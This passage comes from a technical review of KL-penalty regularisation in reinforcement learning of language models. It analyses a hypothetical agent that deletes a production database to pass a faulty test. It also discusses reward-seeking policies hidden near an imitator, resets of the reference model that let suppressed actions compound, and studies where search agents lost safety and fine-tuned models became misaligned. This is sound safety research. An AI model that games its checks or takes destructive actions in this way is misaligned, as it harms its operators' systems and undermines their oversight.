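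The paper's √χ² limit does not need independence. In the proof, the change in the safety rate equals the average of (ρ − 1)s under the reference model, where ρ is the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of χ², which is the average of (ρ − 1)², and the average of s². Since s is never above 1, the paper replaces the average of s² with 1, which leaves √χ².

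When the reference model is almost always safe, that last step gives away a great deal. The rate of unsafe outputs changes by the same amount as the rate of safe ones, so the proof works equally well with 1 − s in place of s. The average of (1 − s)² is at most the reference model's rate of unsafe outputs, q(unsafe). This gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_q[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,q(\text{unsafe})}$$

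With χ² at 0.1 and q(unsafe) at 10⁻⁹, the tighter bound lowers the limit on the change from 0.32 to 10⁻⁵. Even at a χ² of 1, where the original bound rules nothing out, the tighter bound limits the change to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

χ² is hard to estimate. When deletion alone passes the test at β = 0.05, χ² is about 10⁸, so the original bound is around 10,000, while the tighter one is 0.33, exactly the true change. But almost all of that χ² comes from deletion, so an estimate from rollouts misses it until the policy samples a deletion. When π(c) has reached 10⁻⁵, deletion contributes 0.1 to χ², yet 99% of batches with 1,000 visits contain no deletions.

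Cho and colleagues state all these results for the optimal policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz step would also work for a policy in the middle of training, using that policy's own χ², but the theorems do not guarantee that χ² stays small during training, so they do not rule out a temporary rise in π(c). If the agent trains on live systems, a single deletion is enough to do the damage. The paper's experiments address a separate question, which is how often trained models give harmful answers to prompts.

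### When the reference model is a prediction of safe behaviour

The calculations so far take q(c) as given, which Cohen and colleagues warn against when the reference model only imitates trustworthy people. Their argument starts from the fact that a policy can be close in KL to a good imitator without being close to the people imitated. Suppose trusted people never delete the database, but the imitator and the policy both delete it 1% of the time. The KL from the policy to the imitator is zero and the KL from the people to the imitator is 0.01, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite.

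The ideal imitator in the paper's main theorem considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-seeking behaviour from then on. The second program is only slightly longer, because it needs extra code only to describe the event, specify the reward function and search for a good policy. Until the event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about one millionth of the weight of the first.

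A policy that switches to seeking reward after the event then has a total KL of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it acts. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without safety training. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A second model scored the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent was rewarded for positive sentiment. Each conversation was 256 tokens long. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a workable β. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built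 a network that enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few replies, since once the silence was established, the reference model also gave its continuation a high probability. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

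Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were no less frequent, and at 20 nats they became more frequent. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor total KL per episode rather than average KL per token. If the reference model takes a suppressed action with probability 10⁻⁹ per episode, a budget of 10 nats per episode would let an agent take it in about 52% of episodes, and a budget of 20 nats in about 97%.

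The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can steer a predictive model into simple behaviour that its training data almost never contained, while adding little KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test whether near-optimal strategies are simple in general. Silence was also not a suppressed action, because no one had trained Mixtral to avoid it. If q(c) is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁹ in a context that safety training did not cover, and deletion has an advantage of 1, β must exceed 0.109 to keep deletion rarer than asking first. This is more than twice the earlier threshold.

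The argument also assumes that policies with near-maximal reward are likely to be bad. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies can be good. If the reward error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty weakens. However, they doubt that real reward errors are independent of quality. In the database example the error depends on quality, since the faulty test passes because the data is gone.

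As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses about how the trusted people act that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the true description of the trusted people, the imitator never makes an action more likely than they do. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is then within the same KL of the people. In theory, requests for help also become rare, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

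Nobody yet knows how to compute a workable approximation of this imitator for a large model. An ensemble of networks might be a step towards one, but the researchers hesitate to recommend it where catastrophes are possible, because the ensemble could miss a relevant hypothesis. Taking the lowest probability across several safety-trained models would also do little to reduce the catastrophic behaviour that a KL limit allows. If it lowered q(c) from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², a KL of 0.1 in the hazardous context would still allow deletion on about one visit in 200.

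## Reference models and penalty strengths in use

The threshold for β assumes that the reference model gives deletion a probability of 10⁻⁹ throughout training. Many developers replace the reference during training, and several recent open agent models were trained without one. In published recipes that include a penalty, β is mostly between 0.0001 and 0.1.

### What each reference does to a suppressed action

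By update 1,000 of the running example, drift has raised π(c) from 10⁻⁹ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares reference models at that point. The last column gives the average pull of an exact reverse-KL penalty on c's logit, with β = 0.001 and a step size of one. After each update, the moving-average reference shifts 1% of the way towards the policy in log-probability.

| Reference | q(c) | Log-ratio of a deletion | Pull per update |
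|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, frozen | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ down |
| Model from before safety training | 10⁻³ | −3.8 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ up |
| Policy from update 800 (reset every 400 updates) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ down |
| Moving average of past policies | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ down |
| Policy from the previous update | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ down |
| None | – | – | 0 |

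The drift adds 0.01 per update, so none of these pulls matters while deletion is this rare. The choice of reference matters more for the optimum that training moves towards, and for the pull once deletion is common.

With a frozen safety-trained model as the reference, the log-ratio measures the whole rise in an action's log-probability since safety training. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI froze the supervised model from which reinforcement learning began and used it as the reference. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, freezes the model from its first training stage to preserve existing abilities. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the database agent in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns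 Instruction-Tuning*. They took Qwen and Llama models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them to use a search tool, with an objective that includes a KL penalty towards a reference model.

If the reference model predates safety training, the penalty works against safety. Suppose the reference gives deletion a probability q(c) of 10⁻³, and deletion earns the same reward as everything else. The policy's optimal probability of deletion is then also 10⁻³, a million times its starting value. With k3 in the loss, each sampled deletion sharply pushes up the probability of deletion.

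The training schedule in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, suggests that DeepSeek may briefly have used a safety-trained reference. The second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. In the first stage, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, and it kept most of that stage's settings for the second. If it also kept the replacement schedule, the reference from step 1,200 to step 1,600 was the policy from step 1,200, which predates the safety reward. For the first 300 steps with the safety reward, the penalty would then have resisted the changes that reward was producing, though only with β = 0.001. For the last 100 steps, the reference would have been the policy from step 1,600, which had already been trained with the safety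 reward.

### How resets compound

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training continues, and the policy then changes less and less. The team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, particularly when validation scores had fallen or stopped improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same reason for resetting the reference in ProRL, a method for long training runs, and reports that standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

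Suppose π(c) rises tenfold between resets for reasons unrelated to reward. The reference then assigns deletion a probability of 10⁻⁸ after the first reset, 10⁻⁷ after the second and 10⁻⁶ after the third. Just before each reset, the log-ratio to the current reference is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Measured against the original model, it would have reached 6.9 by the third reset.

Resetting the reference model also moves the optimum. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy matches the reference model, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives. A fixed reference therefore keeps the optimal π(c) at 10⁻⁹ however far the policy has drifted, and further training could in principle bring π(c) back down. After three resets, the optimal value is 10⁻⁶, and the penalty works against any return to 10⁻⁹.

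Small increases in a suppressed action's probability can compound into a large one if the reference is replaced many times. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 without supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference every 400, which makes 25 replacements before the end. If an action's probability doubled before each replacement, it would go from 10⁻⁹ to 3.4% in the final reference. The doubling is hypothetical, since DeepSeek did not measure any such action, and R1-Zero started from a base model in which nobody had suppressed one.

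If deletion does earn extra reward, resets also weaken the penalty. The first round of training has the optimum π₁(a) ∝ q(a)e^{r(a)/β}. The second round starts from π₁ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again. After i rounds, each trained to its optimum,

$$\pi_i(a)\propto q(a)\,e^{i\,r(a)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a penalty strength of β/i against the first reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and only deletion passes the test. The optimal probability of deletion is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the first round, 33% in the second and 99.99% in the third. A β that looks safe for a single round can thus be far too low for three.

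*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found this weakening useful. Its agents used tools to solve mathematics problems and learned from preference pairs over several rounds. Updating the reference model after each round gave much better results than keeping the first one. The paper explains that updating in effect optimises the reward without regularisation, which fits a penalty strength of β/i that keeps shrinking.

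A developer could get the same sequence of optima without resets by keeping the first reference and lowering β to β/i in round i. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to the penalty keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round. For a suppressed action, staying near the previous round's policy is a drawback, because that policy may also have drifted towards deletion. With the schedule, an action that earns no extra reward still has an optimal probability of 10⁻⁹ in every round.

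Resetting the reference to the current model preserves improvements in safety as well as losses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used Alpaca-7B, a supervised model, as the frozen reference in its first round, and the model that round produced as the reference in its second. If the first round lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, a penalty toward the old reference would pull it back up in the second round, while the new reference already has the lower probability. A reset is therefore a good idea just after safety training but risky after a long stretch of training for other goals.

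NVIDIA's team recommends resetting the reference model especially after spikes in the KL. A spike may reflect a harmless change of style, but it is also one of the few signs of a larger departure from the original model, and the reset returns the measured KL to zero. Developers could keep track of such a departure by continuing to log the KL to the original model, even if the penalty no longer uses it.

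### The previous policy, or no reference

A penalty toward the policy from the previous update or batch limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used one with β = 0.04 in experiments on models trained from scratch, where no earlier reference existed. The penalty kept the policy close to the data it was learning from. Without it, GRPO's error grew during training when the reward came only at the end of the task.

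Most recipes also limit policy changes through clipping, which compares each sampled token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. If a rewarded token has already become, say, 1.2 times as likely, training stops pushing it up until the next batch of rollouts. The NVIDIA team set the upper limit at 1.4 and the lower one at 0.8. The higher upper limit comes from a method called DAPO and is meant to help the model explore by letting previously unlikely tokens gain probability faster. It would also let a sampled deletion gain probability faster if the deletion passed a faulty test.

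DeepSeek-R1 used a much looser clipping limit in its first stage, allowing a rewarded token to become eleven times as likely before clipping stopped the reward from raising its probability further. Clipping also applies only to sampled tokens, so it doesn't prevent the probability of an unsampled deletion from rising through shared weights.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0, the objective depends only on expected reward, not on the base model. The safety-trained model then influences the result only as the starting point. On-policy training may still keep the model close to that starting point, as it did in the experiments on forgetting, but if the model drifts away, the objective has no term that pulls it back.

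### Published recipes

OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT and included the KL penalty in the reward. Of the strengths it compared, values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also included the penalty in the reward, using β = 0.05 and reducing it to 0.0325 for larger reward models.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) moved the penalty into the loss when it introduced GRPO, to keep calculating advantages simple. It used k3 and β = 0.04. It also describes an iterative version that resets the reference at the start of each round. DeepSeek-R1 kept k3 and reduced β to 0.001. *Through the Valley* (2025), which trained small models to produce long chains of reasoning, used 0.0001. The NVIDIA team used the same value in its reasoning recipe, although it cites DAPO and three other works that argue for removing the penalty.

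*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, but it gives no values. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in a single stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with separate stages. The agent tasks included 24,667 coding tasks in real software environments, scored by rules that check the outcome.

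Recipes from 2026 cover the whole range of penalty strengths. *ReviewGuard* uses a β of 0.1, while *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, uses 0.001. *Euston* calls this value low and says that it makes its separate check of general abilities essential. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, includes a KL term estimated with k3 in its objective, but its list of settings gives β as 0, so the term has no effect. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, uses neither a penalty nor a reference model.

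Lambert reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from the newest open agent models. GLM-5's recipe no longer includes it, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues also settled on a penalty strength of β = 0 for TMax, their recipe for command-line agents.

| Recipe | Reference | Reference updates | β | Estimator and placement | Task |
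|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Supervised starting model | None | 0.02 | k1 in the reward | Following instructions |
| *DeepSeekMath* (2024) | Instruction-tuned starting model | Each round, in the iterative version | 0.04 | k3 in the loss | Mathematics |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) | Supervised starting model | None | 0.05 or 0.0325 | k1 in the reward | Learning from preferences |
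| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) | Recent policy | Every 400 steps | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | Reasoning, then general use |
| *Scaling Up RL* (2025) | Recent policy | When training stalls or scores fall | 0.0001 | k3 in the loss | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Starting model | None | 0.05 to 1; 0.005 with old rollouts | k1 and k3, each in both places | Mathematics, arithmetic puzzles |
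| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Varies by domain; values not stated | k3 with importance weight, in the loss | Reasoning, agents, general use |
| *ReviewGuard* (2026) | Model from the first training stage | None | 0.1 | Log-ratio in the loss | Peer review |
| *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) | Policy that produced the rollouts | Every batch | 0.04 | Reverse KL in the loss | Controlled tests from scratch |
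| *DeepTool* (2026) | None in effect | – | 0 | k3 in the loss, inactive | Reasoning with tools |
| *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | None | – | No penalty | – | Science and mathematics |
| GLM-5 (2026), from Lambert | No KL penalty | – | No penalty | – | Agents |
| Kimi K3 (2026), from Lambert | None | – | No penalty | – | Agents |
| TMax (2026), from Lambert | None in effect | – | 0 | – | Terminal agents |

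The entry for *ReviewGuard* follows its published formula, which adds the average log-ratio to the loss. If the code estimated this average from samples and differentiated the estimate directly, it would be using k1 in the loss, which applies no penalty on average. The formula alone therefore does not show that a β of 0.1 had any effect.

### Why developers weaken or drop the penalty

The simplest reason to train without a reference model is a lack of memory. *Aryabhata 2* used two H100 processors, which could not hold both the policy and a reference model.

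Some developers also drop the penalty because it slows the learning they want. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement. In the TMax experiments, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Shah and colleagues add that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty, so resets may appeal to developers who want to keep some regularisation.

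Long reasoning makes this conflict worse, because a model that learns to check its work over thousands of tokens necessarily moves far from a reference model that answers briefly. The NVIDIA team accepts this argument for base models without supervised fine-tuning. Its own model already produced coherent reasoning at the start of training, and a small penalty kept its outputs varied and training stable. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) adds that a penalty summed over tokens favours short answers, since each extra token can only increase the expected total.

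Lambert also argues that automatic checks are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, so there is less need to keep the policy close to the reference model. This argument is less convincing for an agent that can pass a faulty test by deleting the database.

Agent developers have a more pressing stability problem with rollouts that come from an older policy or from different software. Lambert reports that TMax training was stable below five assistant turns and became less stable past ten. A penalty towards the starting model does little about this problem, because the trouble comes from divergence between the policy that produced a rollout and the policy being trained.

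Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, one of the newer methods that limit divergence directly, replaces the ratio limit in clipping with a limit on total variation, because ratios become erratic for unlikely tokens. This makes training more stable but removes a control that would have responded to a sharp rise in the probability of a rare action. For example, if the probability of a sampled deletion rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ within a batch, its ratio is 100, far above the usual limits, but the total variation is only about 0.001 when all other outcomes are grouped together.

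Dropping a weak KL penalty removes little protection against deletion, because the penalty was too small to stop the model from drifting. Dropping a strong penalty toward a fixed safety-trained reference would remove more protection, because such a penalty can keep deletion rare at the optimum even when a faulty test rewards it.

The finding in *DeepSeek-V3.2* suggests that developers could compromise by using a high β for tasks that involve production credentials and a low β for mathematics. However, the high β would apply only in contexts that occur in training, and the mathematics updates could still change π(c) in those contexts through shared weights.

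### Why β values do not compare directly

**Reward scale.** The effect of a penalty strength β depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is multiplied by a, β must also be multiplied by a to give the same protection, so the quantity to compare is β/a, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* calls the relative penalty. DeepSeek-R1 adds a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. If each is worth 1, a perfect answer earns 2, and β = 0.001 restrains the policy half as much as it would with a maximum reward of 1. The scale of a learned reward model depends on its training, which may partly explain why *Unpacking DPO and PPO* needed a lower β with larger reward models.

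**Normalised advantages.** GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the task reward but not a KL penalty in the loss. If one attempt out of 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the task reward counts about four times as much. A β of 0.001 then acts like 0.00024 on the original reward scale. If half the attempts pass, it acts like 0.0005.

This division also removes the protection that β gives against small reward errors. At β = 0.001, the reverse-KL optimum tolerates an advantage of up to 0.0207. But if one deletion in a group of 16 attempts earns 0.01 more than the other 15, which all earn the same, its normalised advantage is 3.9, the same as if it had earned 1 more. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, *Aryabhata 2* and Shah and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division.

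**Summing and averaging over tokens.** *DeepSeekMath* averages both the advantage and the penalty over the tokens of each output, so their proportion stays the same. Averaging only the KL weakens the penalty relative to the reward. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens with β = 0.001, the penalty for a deletion with a log-ratio of 9.2 is 0.0092 if the code sums the log-ratios and 0.0000092 if it averages them. The β needed to counter a reward of 1 from a faulty test would rise from 0.048 to 48.

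Output length also explains some of the decline in β over the years. *DeepSeekMath* allowed at most 1,024 tokens per output, and DeepSeek-R1 initially allowed 32,768. Multiplying each limit by the corresponding β gives 41 and 33, so a maximum-length output with the same average log-ratio per token would receive roughly the same total penalty under both. A deletion command does not get longer when the reasoning does, so its log-ratio stays the same and the lower β reduces its penalty by a factor of 40.

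**The β in DPO.** DPO has no separate reward, so its β multiplies a log-ratio inside the loss. If annotators prefer y⁺ to y⁻ in 90% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the log-odds between the two have shifted by ln 9/β_DPO from the reference model. At β_DPO = 0.1 this shift is about 22, which multiplies the odds by more than three billion. The shift also depends on how consistent the labels are, and if annotators always prefer y⁺, the loss has no minimum at any finite shift. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.1 worked best. That result does not indicate what penalty strength an agent would need with a pass-or-fail reward.

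Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts the KL penalty coefficient, β, to steer towards a chosen KL. As Lambert describes it, each update changes β in proportion to the relative error in the KL, by at most 2%. At that rate, β can become ten times larger or smaller within about 120 updates, so its initial value is a poor indicator of the penalty's strength later in the run.

### The recipes against the threshold

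The clearest comparison is between recipes with a fixed reference and no division by the group's standard deviation. We assume that the reference model gives deletion a probability of 10⁻⁹ and that all other actions earn the same reward. At the optimum, deletion becomes as likely as all other actions together when deletion's reward exceeds theirs by 20.7β if the gradient follows the reverse KL, or by 2β if it follows the forward KL.

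| Recipe | β | Largest tolerable advantage |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, larger reward models | 0.0325 | 0.67 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, other reward models | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Shah and colleagues, k1 in the reward | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Shah and colleagues, k3 in the loss | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first three values are in the units of a learned reward model. Such models are usually trained on comparisons, with the difference in reward between two responses representing the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. On that scale, an advantage of 0.41 for deletion means a predicted probability of 60% that people prefer it to asking first. The limits of 0.67 and 1.04 correspond to 66% and 74%. A reasonable reward model should not favor deletion, so these penalty strengths could handle one that mistakenly favors it slightly, but not one that favors it strongly.

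Shah and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, a reward of 1 from a faulty test is just within the limit, but the optimal policy would still delete the database on a third of its visits. With k3 in the loss and the same β, the limit is only a tenth of that reward.

The GRPO recipes with normalised advantages do much worse. Suppose that only deletion passes, and that the groups are large. The task reward then pushes c's logit up with a strength of √(π(c)(1 − π(c))), while k3 in the loss pushes it down with a strength of about βπ(c). The two balance at

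$$\pi(c)=\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

Deletion reaches 99.8% with the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* and 99.9999% with the 0.001 from DeepSeek-R1. A β of 1 would still allow 50%, and keeping deletion at 1% would require a β of about 10. The size of the reward doesn't affect these results, because the division cancels it. The developers chose their values for mathematics and reasoning, so this is not a criticism of those runs, but using the same values to train a database agent would provide almost no defence against a faulty test.

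If deletion earns no extra reward, even NVIDIA's 0.0001 has a safe optimum until a reset moves it.

Of the penalty strengths in the recipe table, only the higher ones that Shah and colleagues tested would keep deletion very rare despite a faulty test worth 1. With k1 in the reward, the optimal probability of deletion is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.3 and 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 1. Scores are lower at these strengths, and similar losses have led other developers to choose weaker penalties.

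## Experiments on whether safety survives later training

Several studies have measured how safely language models behave before and after further training, and most used some form of KL regularisation. Their results seem to conflict. Search agents lost some of their caution, agents with simulated tools kept most of theirs, and models trained on mathematics and code became slightly less harmful on average. Only one study varied the strength of a KL term over a wide range while measuring safety, and it used supervised fine-tuning.

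### Search agents that lost some caution

Yang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the database agent, because its models already refused most harmful requests before they learned to use a new tool. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. Some runs used GRPO and others used PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a second network. Both used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the reference was presumably the instruction-tuned model each run started from.

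This penalty was so weak relative to the reward that it could hardly restrain any habit that increased the reward. A correct answer received 1.0 if the output followed the required format, which included a search, and 0.8 if it did not. At β = 0.001, that difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by e²⁰⁰ at the reverse-KL optimum. The GRPO runs used k3 in the loss, which is weaker still.

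The researchers gave the agents 871 harmful instructions, such as a request for help with money laundering. A judge model scored refusal, the safety of the whole answer and the safety of each search query from 0 to 100. Ordinary refusal stayed high after training. With the Wikipedia search, Qwen 7B's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 and Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. With the web search, Qwen's fell from 95.8 to 91.1.

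The researchers then made the agents search before they could refuse, either by asking for this in the prompt or by writing the first words of the agents' replies. The trained agents often turned the harmful request into a query almost word for word and followed it with more specific ones. Search safety fell by up to 69.6% for Llama, from 37.5 to 11.4, and by up to 68.6% for Qwen, from 72.3 to 22.7.

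These falls match the difference between the trained agent's scores with and without the trigger, although the abstract presents them as losses relative to the original models. The original models also did badly under the trigger, scoring about 36 or 37 (Qwen) and 22 to 28 (Llama). When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply, the trained agents scored about 22 to 29 (Qwen) and 11 to 14 (Llama). Reinforcement learning thus seems to account for roughly ten points and the trigger for most of the rest, but this estimate is rough because the two sets of measurements used different prompts and triggers.

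A loss of ten points still matters. Search safety under the trigger fell over 200 steps of GRPO, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The researchers also found a direction in the network's activations associated with harmful queries, and the trained models moved about 2.5 times as far along it as the original ones. Shifting the original Qwen model's activations along this direction could raise its search safety from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction has some influence on what the model searches for.

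All the training questions were ordinary trivia, so training must have reduced safety on harmful requests through shared weights, while the KL penalty measured departures from the reference model only on the trivia. A developer who tested only refusal would also have missed most of the loss of safety. When the researchers began the reply with a refusal followed by a search, Qwen scored 92.5 on refusal but only 46.0 on search safety.

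The study cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have helped, because no two runs differ only in the KL coefficient β. Each of the 16 configurations used only one random seed. GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO did, which the researchers attribute to GRPO giving every token in an attempt the same credit. The two methods also applied the KL penalty differently, but this probably made little difference at a coefficient of 0.001.

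### A penalty on internal representations

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of safety with a second penalty. Before training, they compute the direction in the original model's internal state that separates harmful from harmless searches. During training, they run each attempt, up to the point where the search begins, through a frozen copy of that model and measure how far the internal state points in the harmful direction. If the value is positive, they subtract 16 times that value from the reward.

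This penalty needs no harmful requests, because some ordinary questions also produce a state on the harmful side. In the Qwen run, about 65% of ordinary questions did so during the first 25 steps, and fewer than 1% did by step 50. The penalty therefore had frequent events to act on from the start, unlike a sampled KL penalty on a suppressed action.

After 200 steps, the remedy had undone the damage from reinforcement learning, but the agents were still about as vulnerable to the trigger as the original models. Search safety was 39.7 for Qwen (37.0 for the original) and 24.8 for Llama (22.5 for the original). Accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data brought no further improvement. Training on harmful requests alone, without any task reward, produced agents that stopped searching or searched for the word "query".

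The runs with the new penalty also used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times that of the main runs, so the stronger KL penalty could have contributed to the result. In a control run, the researchers replaced the harmful direction with a random one. None of the 30,016 training queries pointed along it, so the new penalty was always zero, and search safety did not recover. If this run also used a KL coefficient of 0.01, the tenfold increase had no noticeable effect by itself. However, the paper gives no separate coefficient for the control, which was not designed to test the effect of the KL coefficient.

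### A KL term that did reduce misalignment

A much stronger KL term had a clear effect on emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated contexts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of 5,400 examples each. One contained code with hidden vulnerabilities, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The researchers asked the fine-tuned models 24 open-ended questions on other topics and used a judge model to identify misaligned answers.

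The training loss was the usual supervised loss plus λ times a KL term, with the original model as the reference. After training on legal advice, 25.29% of answers to the general questions were misaligned without the KL term, compared with 2.21% with λ = 0.1. The reductions for the other three datasets were also above 90%. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on legal advice, the KL term reduced the rate from 40.83% to 5.83%.

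The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for five values of λ. "General" means the questions on other topics, and "same field" means new questions like those used in training.

| λ | Legal data, general | Legal data, same field | Medical data, general | Medical data, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL term | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
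| 0.03 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Each figure comes from a single run. The difference between the paper's two figures for legal data at λ = 0.1 (2.21% and 2.96%) is a rough measure of the noise, and it is small compared with the effect.

The medical results are the best experimental support for indirect protection, in which a penalty on common behaviour also limits changes in other behaviour. At λ = 0.1, a KL term computed only on medical examples removed 92% of the misaligned answers to unrelated questions but only 31% of those to medical questions. The model therefore still learned much of what the data taught, but far less of it spread to unrelated questions. At λ = 0.3, the model learned little misaligned behaviour on either kind of question.

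This setting favours the penalty more than on-policy reinforcement learning does, because the code compares the two models' logits at every position of fixed training texts, so the KL term does not depend on what the policy happens to sample. The coefficients are also not comparable. If the training data demonstrates a deletion to which the reference model gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, the supervised loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL is lowest when the model deletes 48% of the time. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for deletion alone, the optimal deletion probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The results differ because the supervised loss grows without limit as the model's probability of the demonstrated action approaches zero, whereas the reward for an action is fixed.

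The KL term also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign may stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With λ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But the KL term did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy was 44.55% with the term and 41.60% without it. Unfamiliar material alone evidently doesn't cause the problem. The operator task may have suffered more because it requires answers that contradict the reference model's high-confidence predictions.

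For reinforcement learning, the study measured only what the penalty costs. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO, using three seeds and 100 test problems:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.66% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, β = 1 | 61.3% |

The three-point loss at β = 0.1 is about as large as the standard deviation between seeds, so it could be due to chance, but the losses at 0.3 and 1 are too large for that. The reward in these runs ranged from −2.5 to 9.5, so unless the training code rescaled it, β = 0.1 was a weaker penalty than it would be with a pass-or-fail reward. No one measured the safety of these models, and the runs in which safety was measured did not use reinforcement learning.

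### Mixing in safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by adding safe examples to the training data. Their preferred method selects examples that the aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do. It leaves out refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent, and adds the best remaining examples until they equal 5% of the original data.

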